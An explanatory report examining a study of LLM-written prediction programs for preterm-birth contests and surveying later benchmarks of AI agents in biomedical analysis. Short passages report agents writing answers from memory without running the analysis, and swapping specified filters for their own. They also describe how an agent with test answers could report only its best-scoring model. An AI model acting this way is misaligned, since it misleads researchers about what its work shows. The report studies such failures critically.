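The need for outside validation is clearest in research on gene activity in the mother's blood. In 2016, Heng and colleagues reported that eight genes could help identify women in Calgary who would have a spontaneous preterm birth. Their model identified 65% of the cases and correctly classified 88% of the other women. In *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat this with spare tubes of blood from the same pregnancy cohort. They measured seven of the eight genes. The activity of two was too low to detect in most samples, and only four differed between the preterm and term groups.

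They then returned to the original data, from 165 women, and fitted five kinds of prediction model, from logistic regression to a neural network. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.99 on the training data. It scored 0.54 on Calgary women left out of the training and 0.50, the same as guessing, on 98 women from Detroit. The other four models scored at most 0.59 in Calgary and 0.52 in Detroit.

To test how easily the models could fit noise, Hornaday and colleagues randomly scrambled the labels showing which women had given birth preterm. This left nothing real to learn, but the neural network still had an AUROC of 0.80 on the training data. Its AUROC was 0.49 on the women left out.

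The women in the two cities also differed. Those in Calgary were mostly white and at lower risk, while those in Detroit were younger, mostly African American and much more likely to have had a previous preterm birth. A real link between bacteria and preterm birth in one group might therefore not hold in the other. But these differences cannot explain why the models also failed on other women from Calgary.

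The simplest explanation is that the signal is weak. Wang, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Mechanism and Pathways of Spontaneous Preterm Birth in Different Gestational Tissues*, reviewed 20 studies of gene activity, only four of which had sampled the mother's blood before labour. For the Calgary data, they list 26 genes that differed significantly at 27 to 33 weeks, but none at 17 to 23 weeks. They conclude that researchers still need to confirm whether gene activity can predict preterm birth in practice.

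Hornaday and colleagues also suspect that the 2016 researchers inflated their result by selecting genes before they split off a test set. When Hornaday's team deliberately made this mistake, the neural network's test score rose from 0.55 to 0.85. The team had made the same mistake by accident in an earlier version of the paper and learned of it only when a reviewer pointed it out.

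## What "matched human teams" and "in minutes" mean

Whether AI matched the human teams depends on which LLM-written program and which team one compares. For their main comparison, Sarwal and colleagues set the top LLM against the top teams in the preprint, but the best program on each task against the median team in the published paper. Both abstracts give the same counts of working programs, so the researchers probably reworded the claim without changing the results.

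Replacing a single LLM with the best program on each task changed the comparison as much as replacing the top team with the median team. The preprint's abstract names o3-mini-high as the best LLM, so a reader would conclude that it had equalled the winning teams. According to the published account, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs that beat a winning team, and only on the placental task. Live Science made the same mistake, crediting o3-mini with that win.

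### What it means to match the median team

The median team is the one in the middle of the ranking, which for the blood task is 19th place if the median covers all 37 teams in the final ranking. Anyone could enter, so the middle of the table may include student exercises as well as months of professional work. In the bacterial competition, the organisers gave out a working random forest as a template, which a team could have submitted with few changes. A program that equals the median has done as well as a typical volunteer entry, and a professional analyst might do better or worse.

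The median is also much easier to match on some tasks than on others. On the placental task, the median team's error was 2.5 weeks, twice the winner's 1.24. The runner-up's was 1.3 weeks (presumably also an RMSE), according to the Fritz Lipmann Institute's *FLI Team Achieves Success in International DREAM Challenge on Placental Aging* (2024). The LLM-written program's error was 1.12 weeks, lower than both top teams', which is a far stronger result than matching the median would have been.

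Sarwal and colleagues reported no significance test against the median team and no confidence interval for the median score. "Matches the median" therefore means only that the two scores are close. Because the test set for the bacterial tasks is small, the LLM-written program's true performance on them could be well above or below the median team's.

### How even the conditions were

| Condition | Human teams | LLMs |
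|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Up to five on the blood and bacterial tasks, with the best one counting | One program per task in each language |
| Test scores before the final entry | Yes, on the blood and bacterial tasks | No |
| Bacterial data | Repeated samples, more features and facts about the woman | One sample per woman and fewer features |
| Placental data | Methylation, plus public clinical information that the winners looked up | Methylation only |
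| Description of the task | Written by the organisers before the competition | Written by researchers who already knew the competition's results |
| Result used in the comparison | Top team and median team | Best of three to six working programs |

The extra attempts let teams learn from their test scores and gave them more chances to get lucky. If a team enters five equally good models whose errors are independent, its best score will be 1.16 standard errors better than its average score. On the preterm birth task, the standard error is roughly 0.05, so luck alone could add almost 0.06 to a team's AUROC, about half the gap between the best LLM-written program and the top team. The real benefit was probably smaller, because one team's models tend to make similar errors on the same women, and many teams made fewer than five attempts. In the blood competition, teams averaged 3.8 entries.

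The placental competition also had a leaderboard, but it used different samples from the final test. Gaurav Bhatti, one of the organisers, wrote on the competition's forum that the leaderboard samples came from the same public studies as the training data. The test samples came from a single centre and a fairly uniform population. A model fitted to patterns specific to the public studies' laboratories could therefore do well on the leaderboard and worse on the final test, so the feedback may have misled some teams. An LLM-written program won the placental task, which is the fairest comparison between people and LLMs because nobody could tune a model to the test set.

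The comparison is least fair on the bacterial tasks. Sarwal and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying the data may have put the LLMs at a disadvantage. They could have measured this by refitting the winning teams' models on the simplified data. If the score of the Techtmann lab's default random forest had then fallen from 0.92 to about 0.6, the missing inputs would explain the gap, and if it had stayed near 0.92, the LLMs' choice of method would explain it.

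Simplifying the data also helped the LLMs, because with one sample per woman, a program did not have to combine several scores into one, a step where a single-shot program could easily fail. Sirota told Live Science that the data were "in good shape" from the start, in tables that AI could easily read. This gave the LLMs an advantage over an analyst who starts from raw data, but a smaller one over the DREAM teams, because the organisers had also done most of the cleaning for them.

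The prompts gave the LLMs a similarly modest advantage. The human teams had the same basic information, but the researchers wrote the prompts knowing that each data set had already supported working models, and they could leave out complications that had troubled the teams.

### Choosing the best program after scoring

For each task, the eight LLMs wrote 16 programs, eight in R and eight in Python. Three of the programs worked for the blood task and six for each of the others. Sarwal and colleagues then compared the most accurate program for each task with the human teams. Choosing a program by its test score makes it look more accurate than it is, even if every program is legitimate.

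Suppose four programs predict preterm birth with a true AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Because the test set is small, their scores vary by chance, coming out as 0.47, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.57. Someone who reports only the best score will report 0.57, the same as the study's result on that task. On new groups of women, that program would score 0.52 on average.

The example uses four programs because three of the six that worked on each bacterial task made identical predictions, leaving at most four different sets of predictions. The example probably exaggerates the effect, since all the programs were tested on the same women and chance would move their scores in the same direction. The three programs with identical predictions also had the best score, so a user who picked one of the six at random would have had an even chance of getting it.

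A researcher who had chosen o3-mini-high and R in advance, and used nothing else, would have lost little accuracy on the blood and bacterial tasks. The R programs from o3-mini-high received the accuracy point on all four tasks, so on the blood and bacterial tasks they came within 0.1 week or 0.02 AUROC of the best. The choice of LLM and language mattered more on the placental task, because only 2 of the 16 programs beat the winning team.

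Comparing the best LLM-written program with the top team is reasonable because both results are the best of many. If anything, this favours the people, who made far more entries. Comparing the best LLM-written program with the median team is less even. The median team's natural counterpart is the median LLM-written program, and on every task fewer than half of the 16 programs ran. Leaving out the failures would be defensible, since the organisers also dropped incomplete entries, but the comparison would still need the median of the programs that ran, not the best.

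Testing four tasks also makes a false positive more likely. If people and LLMs were equally good on all four tasks and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance ($1-0.95^4$) that at least one comparison with a top team would have a p value below the study's threshold of 0.05. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0125. The top teams' wins on blood (p < 0.001) and early preterm birth (p = 0.008) meet this stricter threshold, but the LLM-written program's win on the placenta (p = 0.02) does not.

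### Leakage and prior exposure

A test score can also be too high if the prediction model was built using information about the test set. This can happen through leakage, when test data influence the fitting of the model, or through prior exposure, when an LLM's training data included the competition's papers, code or data.

Leakage leaves traces in code, and Sarwal and colleagues found none in the working programs. The programs are short enough to check line by line, and anyone can repeat this on the published files.

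Reading the code would not reveal a problem in the data, such as the 12 people in both the training and test data of the bacterial competition. The methods section of the LLM study does not mention the organisers' correction of this overlap. If the overlap remained, it could have raised the scores of both human-written and LLM-written models.

Prior exposure is harder to detect because an LLM's training data are mostly secret, but dates can rule it out in some cases. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article on the release of o3-mini, gives the model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data end, as October 2023. The Day After AI's blog post *OpenAI ChatGPT o3-mini* gives the same date from OpenAI's documentation and puts GPT-4o's cut-off at June 2024. The GPT-4o date is less certain because OpenAI has updated that model.

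| Task | When the results became public | Before o3-mini's cut-off? | Before GPT-4o's cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Preprint in June 2020, paper in June 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Bacteria | Paper in December 2023 | Probably not in full | Yes |
| Placenta | Runner-up's result in December 2024, test data in July 2025, paper in August 2025 | No | No |

Tarca and colleagues posted their preprint on the blood competition more than three years before o3-mini's cut-off, so o3-mini could well have learned from it. It is less clear whether o3-mini could have learned from the bacterial competition, because *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* came out two months after the cut-off, but teams may have put code or descriptions of their methods online earlier.

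The LLMs are very unlikely to have been exposed to the placental results. DREAM Challenges dates the announcement of that competition to 3 June 2024, around GPT-4o's reported training cut-off. The test data, *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies*, became public on 10 July 2025, the same month as the preprint on the LLMs. All four successful LLMs were available by early 2025. Some chat services can search the web for material newer than their training cut-off, and the methods section does not say whether the researchers had turned this off. However, a search could not have found the placental test data before they were public.

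Where exposure was possible, it could have helped only to a limited extent. Each LLM had to write a program that fitted a prediction model, and a reviewer would have noticed 368 memorised gestational ages in a page of code. Exposure could still have steered an LLM towards a winning method. Tarca and colleagues describe the winning method for the blood task, ridge regression on meta-genes, in some detail. But the LLM-written programs for that task were 0.9 weeks less accurate than the winner, so any exposure did not lead them to match its performance.

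An LLM could also have learned from older research that penalised regression works well for placental clocks. That would be fair, because people could read the same papers. On the competition forum, Bhatti referred Patel to the paper on the 2019 clock.

A live competition would remove most of these doubts, because the test data would be new and an LLM could have the same entry limit and feedback as everyone else. DREAM may be moving in this direction, since DREAM Challenges' *Past Issues of the DREAM Newsletter* lists an August 2025 announcement of "Agentic Tracks in DREAM Challenges".

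### Which times are comparable

The claim about speed mixes several stages of research. Some of the times given for human teams cover writing code, others cover a whole competition, and the longest covers publishing a paper.

| Stage | LLM study | Human teams and competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code for one task | A few seconds to 2 minutes | A few hours to a few days, by estimate |
| Running the code on the placental data | A few hours | Dozens of hours for the top three teams |
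| Getting results | About three months | 73 days for bacteria, 85 days for blood |
| Start of project to submitted paper | Six months | Not reported |
| Start of project or competition to published paper | About 13 months | 14 to 25 months |

The comparison of coding times best supports the claim. If a programmer needs four hours for a program that an LLM writes in two minutes, the LLM is 120 times as fast. However, the programmer's time is an estimate that Gadye gives in the news release, and nobody timed a programmer on these tasks. The LLM's time also covers only one attempt, which may fail. Across all eight LLMs, about one program in three worked.

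Sarwal and colleagues also compare the LLMs' two minutes with the three months allowed for entries to the DREAM challenges. This compares working time with a deadline. In the bacterial competition, a team that wrote its model in one afternoon would have had the same deadline as a team that worked for all 73 days.

The placental programs took a few hours to run, while the top three teams' models took dozens of hours to fit. Both figures measure computing time, although the computers may have differed. The difference has more to do with the statistical method than with who wrote the code. The winning model had 31 submodels, and a person who had written a single ridge regression would also have waited only a few hours.

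The junior researchers had results after about three months, according to Live Science. The two competitions with known dates were each open for slightly less time than that. The researchers had more to do than a single team, because they covered four tasks with eight LLMs and two languages, but the three-month figure does not show that they finished faster than the teams did.

The DREAM teams finished within the competition's few months, although Live Science says the same process took them years. The organisers took longer to check the entries, analyse the best models and write the papers.

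**Publishing a paper.** Gadye compares the LLM project's six months with the "nearly two years" it took to compile and publish the competition results, but the six months run only until the researchers submitted their paper. The two years also don't fit the bacterial competition, which Gadye is describing. It closed in September 2022, and its paper came out 15 months later, on 21 December 2023. The blood competition is a better fit, since its gestational-age part closed in August 2019 and the paper came out 22 months later, though the preprint was online within ten months.

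A fairer comparison is the time each project took from start to publication. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January and the LLM study's preprint appeared in July, which fits a start around January 2025. The paper came out on 17 February 2026, about 13 months later. The placental competition took 14 months from launch to paper, the bacterial one about 17 and the blood one about 25. The LLM study was therefore faster than all three, but beat the closest by only about a month. Sirota also told Live Science that the team "got lucky" with the review process.

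Even this comparison favours the LLM study in one way, because the study reused the competitions' data, test sets and human scores. The competition organisers had to gather data and run a contest, and they did much of that work before the launch. The comparison also favours the competitions, because the LLM study was a benchmark of eight LLMs, and a researcher with one data set and one question would have much less to do.

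Faster coding shortens a project only by the time that coding used to take. If coding takes up a share $f$ of a project and an LLM makes it $s$ times as fast, the new duration is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}}\left(1-f+\frac{f}{s}\right)$$

If coding takes 20% of a 26-week project and an LLM makes the coding 100 times as fast, the project still takes about 21 weeks. An infinitely fast LLM would save only a few more hours.

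The researchers collected 48 files of code for the main analysis. At two minutes each, the LLMs would have written them all in 96 minutes, but the project lasted six months. The slower local LLMs may have taken longer, but writing code would still have been a tiny part of the total time.

### The work that people still did

Gadye attributes the working models to a "junior research duo" with AI assistance, but the paper lists more contributors. Sarwal, Victor Tarca and a third researcher, Claire Dubin, carried out the investigation. Five others designed the methods: Adi Tarca, Bhatti, Stolovitzky, Sirota and Oskotsky. All five had co-written at least one of the papers on the competitions, so they already knew the data and the likely pitfalls when the prompting began.

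Much of this expertise went into the prompts. A mistake in a prompt, such as asking for gestational age at delivery instead of at sampling, could produce a program that runs without errors but predicts the wrong quantity.

The researchers also installed the packages themselves. Some did not exist, so when an installation failed, they had to work out whether they or the LLM had caused it.

Two expert programmers checked the output, the step that took the most specialised knowledge. The LLMs often added a comment before each block of code, which made checking easier. Even a beginner can spot a program that stops with an error, but leakage is much harder to notice because the program runs to the end and produces an excellent score.

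Sarwal and colleagues do not report how many hours any of this took, so it is unclear from the study how much labour the LLMs saved. To measure that, researchers could give analysts of similar skill the same new data set, let half of them use an LLM, and record the hours each person needs to reach a given accuracy. Those hours would have to include time spent on failed programs and on checking the ones that ran.

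## What other tests of AI-written biomedical analysis found

Newer models have overtaken the eight LLMs in the preterm birth study, so its scores do not measure what AI can do now. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four tasks with newer models, so evidence on whether the result holds more widely must come from other data.

### 293 coding tasks from cancer studies

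*Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* tested six LLMs of the same generation, including GPT-4o, on many more tasks. It appeared as a preprint in October 2024, and Nature Biomedical Engineering published a later version in January 2026. The researchers took 39 published studies from cBioPortal, a public collection of cancer data, and broke their analyses into 293 coding tasks, 128 in Python and 165 in R. Typical tasks were plotting the survival of different patient groups or charting which genes carried mutations.

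For each task, the LLM received a question of 50 to 100 words, a description of the tables and the code for any earlier steps. The description listed the column names, yet some programs still referred to columns that did not exist. The code counted as correct only if it passed every test case the researchers had written for the task. This standard is stricter than that of the preterm birth study, which gave most of its points to any program that ran.

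On the first attempt, most of the LLMs solved 40% to 80% of the easy Python tasks, 15% to 40% of the medium ones and 5% to 15% of the hard ones. The researchers rated difficulty by the number of separate operations in their own solution. The DREAM tasks may be fairly easy by that measure, since a program mainly has to load tables, fit a standard model and score it. That would help explain why GPT-4o wrote five working programs out of eight in the preterm birth study.

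The researchers then tried several ways of helping the LLMs. Web search made little difference to GPT-4o, probably because its training data already included the same documentation. Hints from people helped a little, but a step-by-step plan they wrote helped far more, raising the share of correct programs from 35.3% to 56.6%.

When the LLMs could see what happened when their code ran and correct it, the share rose from 34.3% to 45.5%. Most of the gain came in the first two of five rounds. However, the LLMs also saw the test case results, which told them whether their answers were right. A researcher with new data has no known answers to check against, so the gain from retries would probably be smaller.

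#### Where the 74% comes from

Live Science reports that, in the published version, LLMs that devised their own workflow were right less than 40% of the time, but accuracy rose to 74% when the AI drafted a plan and a person reviewed it before any coding.

BioDSA's project web page, *DSWizard*, breaks the results down by difficulty. DSWizard is an agent that explores the data, drafts a plan, turns it into code, then runs and repairs the code. The table compares it with three of the other methods.

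| Method | Easy (30 tasks) | Medium (38 tasks) | Hard (60 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSWizard | 90% | 76% | 48% or 55% |
| Prompt with a plan | 63% | 58% | 48% |
| Prompt with hints from people | 63% | 37% | 13% |
| Coding agent | 50% | 45% | 13% |

The page gives DSWizard's result on hard tasks as 48% in one place and 55% in another. The overall rate of 74% may be the plain average of the rates for the three difficulty groups (90%, 76% and 55%). Nearly half of the tasks are hard, so counting every task equally would give an overall rate of 66% or 69%, depending on which hard-task figure is used. The three groups add up to 128 tasks, which is the number of Python tasks, so the results seem to leave out the R tasks.

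Not all of the improvement can be credited to the human reviewer, because DSWizard also runs and repairs its code, and BioDSA describes a planning phase that the agent can complete by itself. The clearest lesson is that planning helps, since on hard tasks a prompt with a plan did more than three times as well as a prompt with hints.

The researchers also asked five medical professionals to do coding tasks with an LLM-based platform. About 80% of the code the participants submitted came from the LLM. This shows how much of the code they could reuse, but it does not measure the hours saved.

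### Students in biomedical prediction contests

In a 2025 classroom experiment, graduate students used LLMs to enter biomedical contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions like the DREAM challenges. According to *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, their entries did not top the leaderboards but often scored close to the leading human participants.

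This looks better than the preterm birth study's results on three of its four tasks, where the best LLM-written program was about as good as the median team. But a score can be close to the leader's and still rank low, because many entries to a popular contest may differ by tiny amounts. The students could also choose what to ask and which answers to submit.

The LLMs often recommended gradient boosting, and classroom entries that used it tended to score better. The winning team on the DREAM preterm birth task used LightGBM, which is a form of gradient boosting.

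The best prompting method was self-refinement, in which the student asks the LLM for a solution and then asks it to improve that solution. The researchers confirmed the advantage with additional LLMs.

### From a single prompt to an agent

An agent takes self-refinement further, because it runs the code itself and works from the results. It needs a harness, the software that carries out the LLM's commands and returns the output to it. On the blood task, an agent might work like this:

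1. It receives the goal, along with access to a computer and the internet.
2. It downloads the gene activity data and prints the first few rows, which reveal what the columns are called and how the gestational ages are written.
3. It writes a short piece of code, for example to match the ages to the samples, and runs it.
4. The harness adds the output or error message to the LLM's context, the text that the LLM works from.
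5. The LLM corrects the code or moves on to the next step, until it judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or cost.

A single-shot LLM does only the writing in step 3, and it writes the whole program at once. The difference matters most for failures that produce an error message, because the agent can respond to them. It can replace a nonexistent package with a real one, try another route to the archive if a download fails, or look at the table to correct a wrong column name.

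If a program has five steps and each is right 90% of the time, the whole program runs 59% of the time without repairs, and 95% of the time ($0.99^5$) if an agent repairs nine out of ten errors. Agents could therefore have fixed many of the 43 programs that failed in the preterm birth study, provided the LLM was good enough to use the error messages.

A weak signal is harder to fix because a program that predicts preterm birth with an AUROC of 0.57 still runs without an error. An agent could try other methods and might find a better one, but it cannot extract information that the bacterial data do not contain.

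Using an agent could also make the result look better than it is. The files given to the single-shot programs included the test answers, so an agent with the same files could fit 50 models and report the one with the best test score. If all 50 had a true AUROC of 0.57 and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.68, the same as the winning human team. The real inflation would be smaller, but a fair rerun with agents would have to withhold the test answers from them.

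An agent may also miss a mistake in the prompt, such as a request for gestational age at delivery instead of at sampling. Looking at the data might reveal the mismatch, but nothing forces the agent to ask about it.

### How newer agents do on biological data

BixBench shows most clearly how much LLMs have improved since those used in the preterm birth study. FutureHouse built the test from real analyses supplied by bioinformatics experts. It requires an agent to explore the data, run a multi-step analysis and interpret the result. At launch, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the open questions correctly. LLM Stats' *BixBench Leaderboard* now lists GPT-5.5 at 80.5%. The two results may come from different harnesses, but progress explains most of a gap that large.

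Anthropic objects that BixBench's answers are individual scientists' conclusions, which depend on their choice of method, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Anthropic presented its own test in *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026).

Claude matched PhD-level experts on 76 of those tasks and did better than panels of scientists on 23 harder ones, according to *Anthropic's Claude Surpasses PhD Experts in Bioinformatics with BioMysteryBench* (2026). According to the same article, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% on CompBioBench, a test from Genentech and Roche, and 69% on its hardest questions. CompBioBench's 100 separate problems take models less than 20 minutes each on average, so they are closer in scale to the DREAM tasks than to a whole study.

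#### Reproducing whole studies

Scores are much lower when agents have to carry out a complete study. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies and asked for 138 outputs, such as tables of genes whose activity differs between two groups. An output passes if it is close enough to the published one to preserve its main biological meaning. The researchers set the threshold for this with help from domain experts. A model's score is the average share of outputs that pass.

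In August 2026, the scores of 13 models ranged from 0 to 0.48. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), the public leaderboard, has since added newer models:

| Model | Score | Average cost per study |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.515 | $65.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | $33.88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.470 | $13.46 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.463 | $27.01 |
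| GPT-6 Luna | 0.369 | $1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.153 | $88.26 |

With only 20 studies, a single study can change a model's score by up to 0.05, so the order of the top few models means little. The cost differences are more useful. GPT-6 Sol came within about 0.05 of the best score for less than a quarter of the price.

GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights that institutions can run locally, was within 0.02 of the leader in August. The local LLMs that failed in the preterm birth study were much smaller. But *MedAgentGym*, which tested 29 LLMs on biomedical coding, found a large gap between commercial and open models, so the choice of open model matters.

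The agents in Koch and colleagues' test took 6.8 hours per study on average, and the longest attempts took 24 hours. They spent much of that time processing raw data, which the DREAM organisers had mostly done for the LLMs in advance. The agents did worst on large data sets, scoring 0.36 on average when there were less than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 when there were more.

Agents also struggled with long chains of analysis, though their success rate did not fall steadily as the chains grew longer. They reproduced 30% of the outputs that came directly from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. The weakest attempts often ended too early or repeated the same failing command.

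Some failures were trivial. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41 partly because it put outputs from three studies in the wrong format. Even a very good analyst might not reproduce all the published results used as the answer key, because the original researchers may have made errors or left out details of their methods.

The prompts in BixBench3 specify the tools, settings and filtering rules, whereas Sarwal and colleagues let the LLM choose the statistical method. BixBench3 therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a long plan it is given, while the preterm birth study tests whether an LLM can choose and write a short plan itself.

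#### What feedback adds

In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) measured how much agents improve when told that an answer is wrong. They built 97 tasks from published papers and divided them into 662 questions, many of which depend on earlier answers. The agent answers one question at a time in a single long session. The researchers tested 12 models, first without feedback and then with up to three attempts at any question whose answer scored below 0.7 out of 1.

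Average scores, which include partial credit, ranged from 0.43 for Grok 4.3 to 0.57 for Claude Opus 5 without feedback, and from 0.54 to 0.67 with it. Agents reached 0.7, a stricter measure of success, on 15% to 24% of questions at the first attempt and on 22% to 34% within three attempts. Shaked and Nagisetty left multiple-choice questions out of these figures because agents tended to guess one option after another.

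The most common failure was returning far too many or too few results, often because the agent had replaced the specified filter with its own. Some agents wrote whole answers from memory without doing the analysis. Such programs still finish normally, so running without an error is an even weaker sign of success for an agent than for a single-shot program.

Repeating a run catches some mistakes but not others. In OmicsBench, three runs of the same task usually had similar scores. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of 16 image-analysis tasks from biology, scores varied more between repeated runs of one agent than between different agents. Without knowing the right answer, neither the time an agent spent nor a rating of its working process could distinguish a correct run from a wrong one. A University College London evaluation, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*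 (2026), found that some errors recurred identically in independent runs on eye data, so agreement between runs would have made them look like reliable results.

#### Flawed data and weak signals

The LLMs in the preterm birth study received clean data, so they did not have to decide what to do about a faulty measurement or a biased sample. GeneBench-Pro tests this skill with 129 problems that use simulated genetic and medical data, which may contain errors. Each problem requires 3 to 13 statistical decisions that build on one another. The benchmark's developers estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours per problem.

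In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems in the GeneBench-Pro benchmark, or 31.5% in its Pro mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*. GPT-5.5 solved 12.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%. The accompanying paper, *GeneBench-Pro*, reports that models often detected a flaw in the data but continued with an analysis that the flaw had made invalid.

In a test similar to the blood task, Gaudio, Bliss and colleagues asked LLMs to build diagnostic models from RNA in blood (*Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery*). One LLM came close to conventional methods at telling Kawasaki disease from a similar inflammatory syndrome in children, but the results were worse for tuberculosis and chronic fatigue syndrome. As in the preterm birth study, how well the same approach predicted depended on the condition.

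### Agents against human contestants

Few of these tests compare agents with people who worked on the same prediction task. The broadest comparison uses MLE-Bench, a set of 75 Kaggle contests assembled by OpenAI, most of which are not biomedical. *The FM Agent* (October 2025) reported that its agent beat the median human entry in 51.56% of the contests, ahead of two other agents at 48.44% and 44.9%. That rate of about half is broadly in line with the results of the preterm birth study.

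Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, come closer to the DREAM comparison. They used BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical prediction tasks on medical images, drug discovery, proteins and single cells, and compared the results with public human entries. Their system is a team of agents, usually three analysts and six experimenters, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works in four stages:

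1. The agents read the task, propose approaches and criticise one another's proposals.
2. They form teams around the most promising approaches.
3. The analysts queue up experiments, and the experimenters change the code, train the model and record the result, including failures.
4. When a team stops making progress, the agents discuss the results and regroup.

If an improvement is small enough to be due to chance, the agents repeat the experiment before accepting it. When a task has a hidden test set, the answers stay outside the agents' workspace, so the agents can't tune a model to them.

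On average, the system did better than 74.4% of human entries, compared with 66.1% for a single-agent system that used the same LLM and computing budget. The standard errors are 6 to 7 percentage points, so the evidence that the system beat most human entries is stronger than the evidence that it beat the single-agent system. Its average varied by field and was 97% for proteins but 65% for drug discovery.

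On these tasks, agents scored well above the median human entrant, while the best single-shot programs in the preterm birth study had mostly just matched the median. The tasks and the human entrants differ, so comparing the two results does not show how much agents add. The LLM may also have learned from solutions that contestants had published. But the experiment shows that an agent system can beat most human entrants on a range of biomedical tasks, even with an LLM that scored only 0.153 on BixBench3. Agents are evidently better at repeatedly improving one prediction model, with a score to guide each step, than at reconstructing a whole study.

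Repeated improvement does not make up for a weak signal in the data. In a contest to classify brain tumours from scans, the system's AUROC was only 0.54, slightly below the best LLM-written program's 0.57 for predicting preterm birth.

### LLMs that make the predictions themselves

In all of these prediction contests, the LLM writes code and a separate model makes the predictions. Another approach is to describe a patient to the LLM and ask it to predict the outcome. This can work when there are too few patients to train a conventional model, because the LLM already has some medical knowledge.

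Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on three hospital data sets. The models had to predict death within 30 days of sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and which of two types of leukaemia a patient had. Each prompt contained the details and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients, followed by the details of a new patient. The LLM answered with a word such as "survives" or "dies", and the researchers used the probability of that word as a risk score.

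With only 10 example patients, the LLMs had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, which conventional models needed about 50 patients to match. When the researchers removed the names of the measurements and outcomes and rescaled the numbers, the LLMs did no better than conventional models, so their advantage came from prior knowledge of what the measurements meant.

The LLMs ranked patients well but estimated risk poorly. Their probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 even when the predictions were wrong, and the researchers had to correct the probabilities with a separate statistical step. Both researchers work for TinyPred, a company with an interest in prediction from small data sets.

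The advantage shrinks when there is plenty of data. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared older LLMs with gradient boosting on records from two hospital databases. GPT-4 had AUROCs of 0.629 and 0.602, compared with 0.847 and 0.894 for gradient boosting.

At least one newer system has narrowed this gap. Truveta (2026), a health data company, used a chain of LLM agents to predict lung cancer within a year from the records of 500 patients who developed it and 125,000 who did not. The agents had no training on the task, but their AUROC was 0.871, about the same as that of trained models or slightly lower.

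None of this transfers easily to the molecular data in the preterm birth study. The version of GPT-4o that Bigan and Dufour used can take in 128,000 tokens at a time. A single placenta has about 360,000 methylation readings, so even at one token per reading, the data for one placenta would not fit, let alone 10 examples. Most of the readings also lack the familiar medical meaning, like that of "age" or "creatinine", that gave the LLMs their advantage.

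## Reactions to the study and what it means for researchers

The senior researchers draw different lessons from the results. In Gadye's news release, Marina Sirota says AI could relieve "one of the biggest bottlenecks in data science: building our analysis pipelines", the series of programs that turn raw data into results. Adi Tarca says researchers with little data-science training "won't always need to form wide collaborations or spend hours debugging code". Tomiko Oskotsky credits open data, which pooled "the experiences of many women and the expertise of many researchers".

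Oskotsky's point is the best supported, because without public data and earlier human scores there would have been nothing to compare the LLMs with. The study supports Sirota's point, but only for writing code. It did not test Tarca's point, because experts helped design the prompts and checked the output.

### What outside scientists said

Live Science interviewed three scientists who had not worked on the study. In their quoted remarks, they discuss AI in medical research generally and do not assess the preterm birth scores. No later paper appears to have examined those scores in detail.

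Ian McCulloh, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks people exaggerate AI's errors and overlook their own. He described a client who complained that an AI system missed 15% of cases, unaware that the client's own employees missed 25%. Comparing AI with people is sensible but not enough for preterm birth, because the median team also did little better than guessing. Researchers also need to consider the miss rate alongside the false-alarm rate, because a program could avoid missing any cases by flagging every woman.

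Ethan Goh, a physician and researcher at Stanford University, said that health care lacks standard benchmarks for AI. Benchmarks are expensive to produce, and new models soon achieve high scores on them. Goh's group aimed to develop standards by the end of 2026. The DREAM data were an inexpensive benchmark because the human scores already existed, but the data will be less useful for testing newer LLMs, whose training data may include the placental test set.

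Zifeng Wang, a co-author of the 293-task study and co-founder of Keiji AI, wants AI systems to show their plans and intermediate steps so that researchers can check them. This could help people who don't read code. Suppose an AI system plans to pick the 500 DNA sites most closely linked to age in all the samples, then split the samples into training and test sets. Anyone who knows about leakage can see the mistake more easily in this plan than in a page of R, but someone who has never heard of leakage would probably approve the plan.

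### How the press reported the study

Much of the coverage followed the news release and repeated its mistakes. The human results came from competitions held between 2019 and 2024, but Gadye writes that teams of scientists and a team paired with AI "were given the same task", which sounds like a live contest. SciTechDaily's *AI Chatbots Just Outperformed Human Teams in Analyzing Medical Data* (2026) describes "a direct comparison" between teams with and without AI. Digital Journal's *Generative AI beats human research teams for analysing pregnancy data* describes researchers assigning the same tasks to different groups, and TUN's *AI Chatbots Help Predict Preterm Birth From Big Data in Minutes* calls the study a "head-to-head test".

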